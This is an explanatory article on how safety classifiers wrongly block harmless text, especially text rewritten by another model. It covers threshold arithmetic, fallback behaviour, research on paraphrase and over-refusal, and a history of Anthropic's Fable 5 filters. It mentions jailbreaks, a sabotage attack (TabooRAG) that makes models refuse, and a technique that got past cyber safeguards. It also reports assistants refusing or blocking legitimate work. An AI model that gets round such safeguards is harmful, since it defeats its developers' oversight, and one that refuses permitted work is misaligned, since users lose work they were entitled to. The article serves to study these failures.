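# Text from one language model that triggers another model's safety blocks

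## How safety systems stop a conversation

Companies that run AI chat assistants usually pair the assistant with a safety classifier, a separate model that scores text for prohibited content and can stop the conversation. Some safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are themselves language models and are called guard models. All safety classifiers make mistakes. One kind of mistake begins when a person takes text written by one language model (the source model) and has a second model (the rewriting model) rephrase or continue it. The person then gives the result to a deployed assistant (the target assistant) with a harmless request, and the target's safety classifier blocks the conversation.

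Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of text from one language model triggering another model's safety blocks. The available evidence consists of company documentation, user complaints and experiments on related problems, and interpreting any of it requires knowing which part of the system did the blocking.

### Refusals and blocks

Developers train an assistant to refuse certain requests in its written replies. A safety classifier instead takes the prompt, the reply or both as input and returns a score, which the software around the assistant uses to decide whether the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on the company's Astra model, lists trained refusals and classifiers as separate layers, backed by offline detection of misuse.

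Either layer can act on the same request. In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, a user who wants to check a security fix asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw in React, a web programming library. The user may get a notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", with advice to rephrase, or a reply in which the model declines to write the exploit and offers defensive help.

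If the request was harmless, the model's refusal is an over-refusal, while the block notice is a false positive, in which the classifier marked harmless content as harmful. Retraining the assistant won't fix a false positive, because it doesn't change the classifier. The assistant may also receive no signal that its reply was blocked. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which documents the filters on the company's Gemini models, states that the filters don't directly influence the model's behaviour and that a blocked reply sends the model no feedback.

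A user who says "Claude refused" may mean that a classifier blocked the response or that the model itself declined, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, software that uses Claude through the API (the programming interface) receives a "refusal" code when a classifier intervenes, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. But an Anthropic billing guide for one of its newer models describes both as arriving under the "refusal" code, with a separate field to name the classifier responsible.

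### Scores and thresholds

The classifier gives the text a score, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The system blocks text that scores at or above a set threshold. Harmful text that scores below the threshold gets through, which is called a false negative.

Google shows developers the scores its safety filters assign. The Google Cloud version gives separate scores for the probability and severity of harm in each of four categories (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), then rates each score negligible, low, medium or high. The developer picks the level at which blocking starts. In Google's sample code, the developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The sample output in Python shows a harassment probability of 0.72, which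 counts as medium. The code uses the strictest setting, which blocks anything rated low or higher, so the reply never appears, though the most lenient setting would have let it through.

The sample for the Go programming language uses the same prompt and settings, but its harassment score is 0.0003 and the filter blocks nothing. The two samples name different Gemini versions, and the score is for the reply, which can vary from run to run. Because these are documentation samples, they can't measure how unstable the filter is, but they show that a prompt has no fixed score when the classifier reads the reply.

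Text can also have a high probability of being unsafe but low severity, or the reverse. Google's *Safety settings*, written for the simpler Gemini API, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would call the second more severe. That API blocks on probability alone, whereas the Google Cloud version uses both scores by default. On recent Gemini models, the adjustable filters are off by default, but built-in protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on.

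When a classifier's threshold is lowered, the system still blocks every text it blocked before, plus any that score between the new threshold and the old one. Some of the newly blocked texts are harmful, which is the reason for lowering the threshold, and the rest are harmless. Catching more harmful texts without blocking more harmless ones requires a classifier that separates the two groups better.

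### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmful conversations are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags only a small percentage of harmless ones can still block many more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 blocks would be correct.

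In general, if *p* is the share of harmful conversations, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

share of blocks that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table moves the threshold up and down from the example. All the rates are invented for illustration and describe no company's system.

| Threshold | Harmful caught, of 100 | Harmless blocked, of 999,900 | Correct blocks |
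|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (80% caught, 0.01% wrongly flagged) | 80 | about 100 | 44% |
| As in the example (95%, 0.1%) | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Lower (99%, 0.5%) | 99 | about 5,000 | 2% |

The classifier in the bottom row blocks four more harmful conversations than the one in the middle row, and about 4,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the harm. If each of the four conversations could have helped somebody build a biological weapon, a company might reasonably accept it, and most users would still never see a block. The 9% also depends on how common harmful conversations are. If 1 conversation in 100 were harmful, about 91% of the middle-row classifier's blocks would be correct.

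A false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average over all harmless conversations. The rate can be much higher for some kinds of harmless text, which matters a good deal for rewritten text. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* gives examples for filters meant to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Encoded strings, the long hexadecimal labels that version-control tools produce, and long instructions with complicated conditions can all trigger these filters, despite having nothing to do with weapons, because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. Anthropic gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

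Companies publish few false-positive rates for their safety classifiers, but Anthropic's billing rules offer indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company charges for requests about biology, developing competing AI models or extracting Claude's reasoning even when its classifiers block them before any output. It chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives in them. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, which suggests that it trusts that classifier less.

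### What the user sees

A conversation-level block stops the whole conversation rather than a single answer. It takes several forms, the simplest of which is a paused chat. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, on the forum Hacker News, pell reported asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine and receiving only a notice headed "Chat paused", with an offer to continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. This is one user's report, but in the notice Anthropic acknowledges that the model's extra safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats".

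A safety system can also block a reply while the assistant is writing it. Assistants usually stream their replies, sending text as they produce it, and a classifier that reads the reply may not reach its threshold until several paragraphs are on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial reply as incomplete and discard it. Google Cloud's filters empty the reply field automatically. A user of Google AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models, complained in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* that the filter used to stop at the offending point and leave the earlier text visible, but now erased the whole reply.

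When a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI sometimes delays the response while it runs further checks, to avoid leaving a half-finished reply. If the checks fail, no text appears. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that API customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep may still receive a cybersecurity error partway through a response.

In fallback, the system hands the flagged request to another, usually weaker, model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged biology request to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 5, and a flagged cybersecurity request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Fable models have a similar arrangement. The user sees a notice, and the chat stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses instead. Attempts to extract the model's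 reasoning do not trigger fallback.

OpenAI has also used fallback. Under the rules in *Cyber Safety*, the company sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. It acknowledged that activity unrelated to cybersecurity might occasionally trigger the switch. Google's safety pages describe blocking single requests and replies, but not pausing a chat or falling back to another model.

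Claude can also decide to end a chat itself, which is easy to confuse with a classifier's block. Anthropic announced this feature for its consumer chat apps in August 2025 (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*). It instructs Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Claude is not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, though it is highly uncertain about the model's moral status.

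After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can immediately start another chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A chat that stops after a harmless first request, with a notice about safety filters, doesn't fit this description.

### Why a block persists

Changing the subject often doesn't get a stopped chat going again. A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the application resends the earlier messages each time. In the code samples in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, each follow-up request contains the previous messages with the new one added at the end. The classifier receives the same messages, so if it flags a passage the user pasted in on the third turn, that passage is still there on the fourth, when the user asks for a soup recipe.

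Anthropic tells developers that they must reset the conversation after a classifier refusal, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused it or by clearing the history. Continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". For about an hour after a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's API can send later turns straight to that model, to avoid paying for an attempt that "would predictably be declined again on every turn".

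The risks of a false positive on each turn of a chat aren't independent, because each check mostly covers text that was already checked. If they were independent, a 0.1% risk per turn would give a harmless chat of fifty turns about a 5% chance of at least one block. Because the checks overlap, a chat that has failed one will probably fail the next, while turns that have already passed several checks, such as the first ten in a chat that has passed ten, probably won't cause a block later.

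Text that the user never typed can also trigger a block. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, and text from a rewriting model can arrive through any of these. A user who knows which pasted paragraph caused the block can easily delete it, but starting a new chat may not help if the passage is in memory or in a file that the assistant opens again. That last point is an inference from how the checks work, and Anthropic doesn't discuss the case.

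Anthropic tells users who switch back to the stronger model that editing the earlier message often helps. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests a narrower request with less unnecessary detail, but adds that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. Both companies assume that the classifier's decision can depend on how a request is phrased. If so, a rewording made for reasons unrelated to safety could also push a harmless text over the classifier's threshold.

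OpenAI's safety restrictions can persist across chats. For GPT-5.6, it warned that an account with many recent risky-looking requests might temporarily face extra checks on every request, whatever the subject, and that activity in Codex, its programming tool, could affect ChatGPT. On the API, OpenAI can cut off an organisation that keeps crossing its risk thresholds, usually after seven days. It can also block the code a developer uses to identify a single end user, but it cannot currently lift such a block.

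## What happens when a second model rewrites or extends the text

Suppose a biology teacher asks a chatbot, the source model, to write a page for a class of fifteen-year-olds on how manufacturers make the yearly flu vaccine. The page mentions the class, explains in plain words that manufacturers grow the virus in hens' eggs and then inactivate it, and contains nothing a school textbook wouldn't. The teacher finds it a bit thin and asks a different chatbot, the rewriting model, to make it livelier and more professional. The new version is three pages long. It names virus strains and laboratory equipment, describes infection as attack and invasion, adds a history of past pandemics, and no longer mentions the class. The teacher pastes it into the target assistant, asks for ten quiz questions, and gets a "chat paused" notice.

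The target's safety classifier scores the three-page version without seeing the original page. In some systems it also scores the assistant's reply, which will probably repeat the new vocabulary. The rewriting model could have raised the score by substituting alarming words, adding technical detail, making the text longer, or removing the context that showed its purpose. The evidence is good for alarming words, suggestive for technical detail and mixed for length. For missing context, the only direct measurement suggests the opposite effect.

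The teacher triggered the block by accident, which could happen to anyone who moves a draft between assistants. Researchers rewrite text deliberately to test safety systems. The OR-Bench benchmark, for example, uses model-rewritten prompts to measure over-refusal. A saboteur could stop other people from using an assistant with an attack like TabooRAG, in which one model writes documents that make others refuse. Researchers and saboteurs can generate many versions and keep the ones that work, so their success rates are a poor estimate of the risk to a teacher who submits one version that nobody picked for its effect.

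### The closest documented cases

Nobody appears to have published a first-hand report of this exact pattern, in a paper or on a forum. The nearest case is in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a study of gaps in the written rules that developers train models to follow. The researchers had three language models write requests that set two values against each other, then used models to produce variants in which the user strongly favours one value. They sent more than 410,000 of these requests to twelve assistants.

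On biology, the researchers found many harmless requests that Claude Opus 4 refused and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, such as one for a synthetic biology study plan. They attributed the difference mainly to the classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus 4. But they didn't compare the variants with the original requests, so the rewriting may have made no difference. They also selected the requests on which the two models disagreed most, so their examples can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

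*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) compared originals with rewrites, but it tested guard models without a target assistant. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from a dataset about toxic language and then rephrased each answer while keeping its meaning and tone. Six guard models scored all the versions. Depending on the guard model, 0.06% to 0.8% of the answers it had confidently rated safe had at least one rephrasing that it rated unsafe. Among answers with middling scores, 24% to 83% had a rephrasing that changed the verdict in either direction. Ordinary rewording seems much more likely to change the verdict on text near the threshold than on text well below it.

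Unusual styles had a much larger effect. When the researchers had answers rewritten as legalese, pirate talk, Shakespearean English or melodrama, between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe answers had at least one rewrite that the guard model rated unsafe. If a teacher asks for a livelier draft, its style is presumably between these and a plain paraphrase.

Both sets of figures probably overstate the risk of a single rewrite, because an answer counts if any of its rephrasings changes the verdict. Some rephrasings also changed the meaning. The small model that wrote them also decided which ones were equivalent to the original, and on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%. In one published example, a dry sentence about people having to return to their national jurisdictions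 became a demand that they go back to their own country. The guard model's safety rating fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and many readers would agree with the lower rating.

### Technical detail

Adding technical detail could trigger a block if the classifier reacts to a field's vocabulary rather than the user's intent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks that experts had adapted from published studies, and on 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, typically in an attached data file. The provider's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. In one routine task, the agent had to come up with small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, the sort of work that goes into antivenom.

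Wintermute and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of model and agent software, and nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which the researchers take as a sign that surface wording triggers the filters. That correlation would also appear if some companies were stricter about all biology, but this explanation doesn't fit the higher refusal rate on routine tasks as well. The routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", and the experts had kept such obvious terms out of the hazardous ones.

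Guard models that anyone can download have a similar problem. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard 3 blocked 11.3% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins. A small classifier with biomedical training blocked 1.0% of them and caught 98.9% of the study's harmful prompts, so technical language doesn't have to cause false positives.

Neither experiment compared a plain text with a more detailed version of it. It is reasonable to infer that extra detail raises the score, but the teacher's original page might have triggered the block too.

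### Alarming words

Several experiments show that guard models flag harmless text because it sounds dangerous. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes the one most like a rewrite, which took 218 harmless image-question pairs and made a version of each with alarming or safety-related wording. The paper's proposed detector wrongly flagged 18% of these versions, and rival detectors flagged between 45% and 82%.

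The number of suspicious words can also matter. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%, or only three prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none.

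How often harmless text is flagged depends heavily on the classifier. In *Exstill* (2026), four guard models flagged 9.8% to 29.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal states instead of its text. These classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a computer process. A commercial service that *SITO* (2026) examined flagged only 1.3% of harmless English texts designed to resemble harmful ones.

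Assistants' own refusals show a similar pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a contest in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three assistants from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The paper calls the two groups equivalent in meaning, but the rates are consistent with simply sorting all 2,390 requests by whether they contained such words, so the requests with alarming words may also have asked for riskier things.

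The words alone also poorly predicted which requests the assistants would refuse. A predictor that used only the presence of such words or a claim of authorization scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83. Swapping a single word may therefore have less effect than shifting the tone of a whole passage, and a rewriting model can easily shift the tone. None of these experiments measures how often a rewriting model adds alarming language when the user asks only for a better draft.

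### Missing context

When Anthropic's filters block a message, the company advises the user to explain their legitimate purpose and to surround any encoded strings with text about how and why they use them. Anthropic gives no figures on how well this works, but if it does work, a rewriting model that removes the explanation should make a block more likely.

Campbell and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar test. They took the contest requests in which students had said they were authorized or on the defending team, and had a language model remove those claims while preserving the technical content. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that the assistants had learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too, or that the claims drew attention to how sensitive the request was. Requests that combined a claim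 of authorization with alarming words had the highest refusal rate, 50%.

In this experiment, other models refused less often when given one model's rewrite than when given the original text, which served as the control. That doesn't settle what happened to the teacher, because the experiment measured refusals by the assistants, not blocks by a safety classifier, and "I am authorized to do this" is a different kind of context from "this page is for a school class". A classifier might well give the school class some weight, but no published measurement seems to cover that case.

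### Longer text

Lengthening a text can raise or lower the score. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 1,569 harmless requests from tests of over-refusal and checked whether five guard models changed their verdicts.

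About 14% of the verdicts changed. On average, a third of the changes were new false positives and the rest corrected old ones, so very roughly 5% of requests were newly flagged and 9% newly cleared. The harmless padding reduced false positives overall, perhaps because guard models associate encyclopedic text with safe content. This doesn't help the teacher if the original page would have passed, because padding could then only leave the verdict unchanged or create a false positive.

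Length was probably not the main cause, because in a separate test on harmful requests, adding one document changed most of the verdicts that adding ten did. The results were less encouraging when the guard models judged an assistant's reply to a harmless request instead of the request itself. The researchers checked 50 of those changed verdicts by hand, and 62% had gone from right to wrong.

Some classifiers get worse on long text for technical reasons. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a method that compares a language model's internal state after reading a text with its states for 100 short stored examples, half of them acceptable. The method's score for telling harmful from harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.74 on short inputs to 0.55 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Using longer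 stored examples for longer inputs raised it to 0.72. These figures don't separate false positives from missed harm, and the long texts weren't extended versions of the short ones.

### Was the block a mistake?

If the rewriting model added prohibited content, the block was correct and is not evidence of brittleness. While making the teacher's text livelier, for example, the model might have added a passage on how to make a flu virus spread more easily, which the teacher could miss in three pages of new text.

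A fair test needs the original text as a control, and labels that don't come from any of the models involved. The tester sends the original page to the target assistant in a new chat, with the same request for quiz questions, and does the same with the rewrite in another new chat. People who know the subject, but don't know which version triggered a block, then judge both versions against the target company's rules. If the rewrite triggers a block, the result depends on the other two answers:

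| Does the original pass? | Does the rewrite break the rules? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | False positive, caused by the rewriting |
| Yes | Yes | Correct block |
| No | No | False positive, but the rewriting may have nothing to do with it |
| No | Yes | Correct block of the rewrite; the original needs its own label |

The labels have to refer to the company's rules because a company may choose to block some legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that developers may reasonably set different limits. A filter that blocks detailed virology on its owner's instructions may be too strict, but it isn't malfunctioning. Strict rules can't explain the top row of the table, though, where neither version breaks the rules but only one gets through the filter.

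One run of each version isn't enough, because a single pass followed by a single block could be chance. Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times and found that refusals varied between runs. Repeated testing may also set off OpenAI's extra checks on the account, and mixing the order of the two versions helps keep the effect of those checks from being mistaken for an effect of the rewriting. If the difference persists, the tester can undo one change at a time, for example by restoring the line about the class, to find out which one matters.

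*SITO* includes a stricter kind of control, the minimal-edit contrast, in which a harmful text and a harmless one differ by a small edit. A classifier that flags both has probably reacted to what they share. Every false positive on the study's original Ukrainian texts came from one of these contrasts.

The tester should also keep the exact wording of the notice, because not every block comes from a safety classifier. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that this error generally comes from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material. A teacher who asked for the whole page back with light corrections could conceivably get this error if the rewriting model had closely followed a published text.

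### The odds over many attempts

If each check has a probability *p* of a false positive, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one block in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a user submits 100 harmless texts to a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If a tester generates 50 harmless variants of one passage, each with a 2% chance of a block, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Both rates are invented for illustration.

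Assuming independence causes little error for 100 unrelated texts, because the chance of at least one block can't exceed 10% (100 times 0.1%) however the checks are related. The assumption is much less reliable for fifty variants of one passage or successive turns of one chat. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals cluster. Among the ten requests most similar to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the ten most similar to an answered one.

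Clustering can greatly change the answer. Suppose that 4% of harmless passages are sensitive, meaning that each of their variants has a 50% chance of triggering a block, and that variants of all other passages never trigger one. The average is still 2% per variant, but the chance that fifty variants of a randomly chosen passage produce at least one block falls from 64% to about 4%. For a sensitive passage, at least one block is almost certain.

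Anyone who reports a block should say how many versions they tried. A screenshot of a block on one harmless variant shows a false positive, but if it took fifty attempts, the classifier passed the other forty-nine.

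## The Claude Fable 5 filters and their false positives

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it had deliberately set to block some harmless requests. Users began complaining within a day, and by early September the company had changed the filters at least four times. In one complaint, the model's own answer triggered the block.

### What the classifiers covered

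Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, has added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic said at launch that when these classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Later turns resend the flagged text, so one flag can keep the rest of the chat on the weaker model.

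Fable 5's filter for biology and chemistry was especially broad and redirected most requests in both fields. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that a narrow filter would stop well-funded groups from using the model for dangerous research. In one of its tests, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a type used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

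Many of the blocks on biology questions were therefore intentional. Blocking a student who asks how cells divide is a false positive because the question is harmless, but the classifier may have done what Anthropic trained it to do. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, and a session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with twenty. Most of the affected sessions were probably harmless. If the true figure was close to 5%, half of the affected sessions would be one in forty of all sessions, and it seems very unlikely that so many contained a harmful request. The rate also varies widely between users. Somebody who drafts contracts with Fable 5 might never see a fallback, while a biology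 teacher might see one every day.

In return, the filters were hard to get past. An outside partner tried harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even with any of 30 public jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). A bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. But these tests measure only how much harm gets through, so a classifier that blocked every request would get a perfect score.

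The system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about user wellbeing, bias and the company's usage policy. The complaints could still be accurate, because the classifiers block requests separately from the model's own refusals.

### The hidden safeguards

Anthropic planned to treat requests about building frontier language models differently, by making Fable 5 less useful for them without falling back to another model, so the user would not be told. The system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, gives examples of such work, including pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. According to the passage Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included modifying the prompt and applying steering vectors, which shift a model's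 internal activity while it writes.

Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It estimated that the restrictions would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model, because a researcher whose questions triggered the safeguard would record a poor score and have no way of knowing why. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert described the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but intellectually consistent, and the hidden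 safeguards as the damaging part.

Anthropic backed down within 48 hours. It apologised, said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. It also revised the system card to match.

The company expected the change to cause more false positives. Its developer account, which Willison quoted, explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt failed and can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. To withstand this, the classifier has to cover many variations on the forbidden request, which makes it catch more harmless requests too. An attacker learns much less from an invisible safeguard, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release it sooner "with very few false positives". A spokesperson told Fortune that users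 might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

The argument makes sense, but outsiders could not have checked the claim of very few false positives. A user who triggered a hidden safeguard by mistake would have received a worse answer and probably blamed the model. With a notice, the user can complain, reword the request or test which sentence triggered the safeguard. The notice would be equally useful to a saboteur looking for harmless text that triggers blocks. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

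### What users reported

The day after the launch, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article on the technology site The Register, described customers whose harmless questions Fable 5 would not answer. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion (a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease) is without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

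The prion case follows from Anthropic's decision to block most biology. A greeting isn't about biology, hacking or distillation, so a block on "hello" would be a mistake under Anthropic's rules. The word itself seems unlikely to trigger a classifier, so something else the model read, such as stored memory, may have been responsible.

Another user reported a block on a letter-counting task that contained one alarming word. That word probably triggered the block, given how guard models react to such vocabulary, but the user would have to repeat the task with a neutral word to confirm this.

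Two complaints came from people who write about AI safety. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, reported blocks on queries about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment was not on Anthropic's list of restricted subjects, though questions about how to train a model can resemble questions about building a competing one. Mowshowitz couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card. The 319-page card discusses biological weapons and hacking at length, so a classifier that reacts to subject matter could easily flag it. A long summary of the card by another model could presumably be flagged too, since it would have to mention the same subjects.

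The entrepreneur Danielle Fong described the case most relevant to model-written text. By Fong's account, Fable 5's answer, not the request, triggered the block. This is quite possible, because Anthropic's classifiers check answers as well as requests. A user can therefore ask a harmless question in harmless words and still lose the conversation because of vocabulary or detail in the model's answer.

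In Fong's case, Fable 5 wrote the answer and its own classifier flagged it, so the report gives no evidence that the same text would also trigger the safety classifier of a different company's assistant. The report also doesn't compare the flagged answer with a plainer one that makes the same points.

Reports like these are good evidence that false positives exist, which Anthropic had admitted at the launch anyway. They can't give a rate, because people post the blocks that surprise or annoy them and nobody posts an ordinary session in which nothing happened. If Fable 5 had a million sessions in its first days, even a false positive in one session out of a thousand would have produced a thousand possible complaints, easily enough to fill a news article. (The million is invented for illustration.)

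### Changes between July and November

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

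Claude Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for how often it flags harmless requests.

The new classifier probably prevented little harm directly. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, the model that answered blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic defends a wide filter on the grounds that most jailbreaks are narrow. An attacker who gets slightly past a wide filter reaches only the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful. With a smaller margin, the same jailbreak might expose something dangerous. That is a good reason to block some harmless requests, but it doesn't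 determine how many. The people affected are mostly programmers with ordinary bugs.

Some users concluded in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the model itself hadn't changed; a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

The biology filter became more permissive in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to spell out harmless uses in detail. The company also asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

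Assuming that Anthropic compared the two classifiers on similar requests, that number means the new classifier lets through at least 85 of every 100 requests that caused a fallback under the old one. Either the new classifier misses a good deal of dangerous material, or the great majority of the old fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The second explanation is much more likely, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm). However, Anthropic did not publish how often the new classifier misses harmful requests.

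Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on lab results, symptoms and educational biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. The teacher's original flu page is plainly school biology, but the rewritten version looks more like virology, so it might still trigger a fallback.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before, and defined a false positive as flagging benign content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model defines false positives more narrowly, as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin is therefore a false positive only under the announcement's definition. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1, whose hacking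 abilities had improved. A wider margin can block more harmless requests by design even as false positives in the system card's sense fall. The system card also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

A benchmark comparison shows the effect of the false positives more clearly than user complaints, which lack a control. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, so Mythos 5.1 can serve as the control. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

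The gap differs from the false-positive rate because a wrongly flagged task lowers the score only if Mythos 5.1 would have solved it and the fallback model doesn't. The share of flagged tasks may well be larger than the gap. For example, if Mythos 5.1 solved 90% of the flagged tasks and the fallback model solved 60% (both figures are invented), a gap of 5.1 points would mean that the classifier flagged about 17% of all tasks, since 5.1 divided by 0.3 is 17. Ordinary chats probably trigger the classifier less often, because command-line tasks involve many steps and a lot of code.

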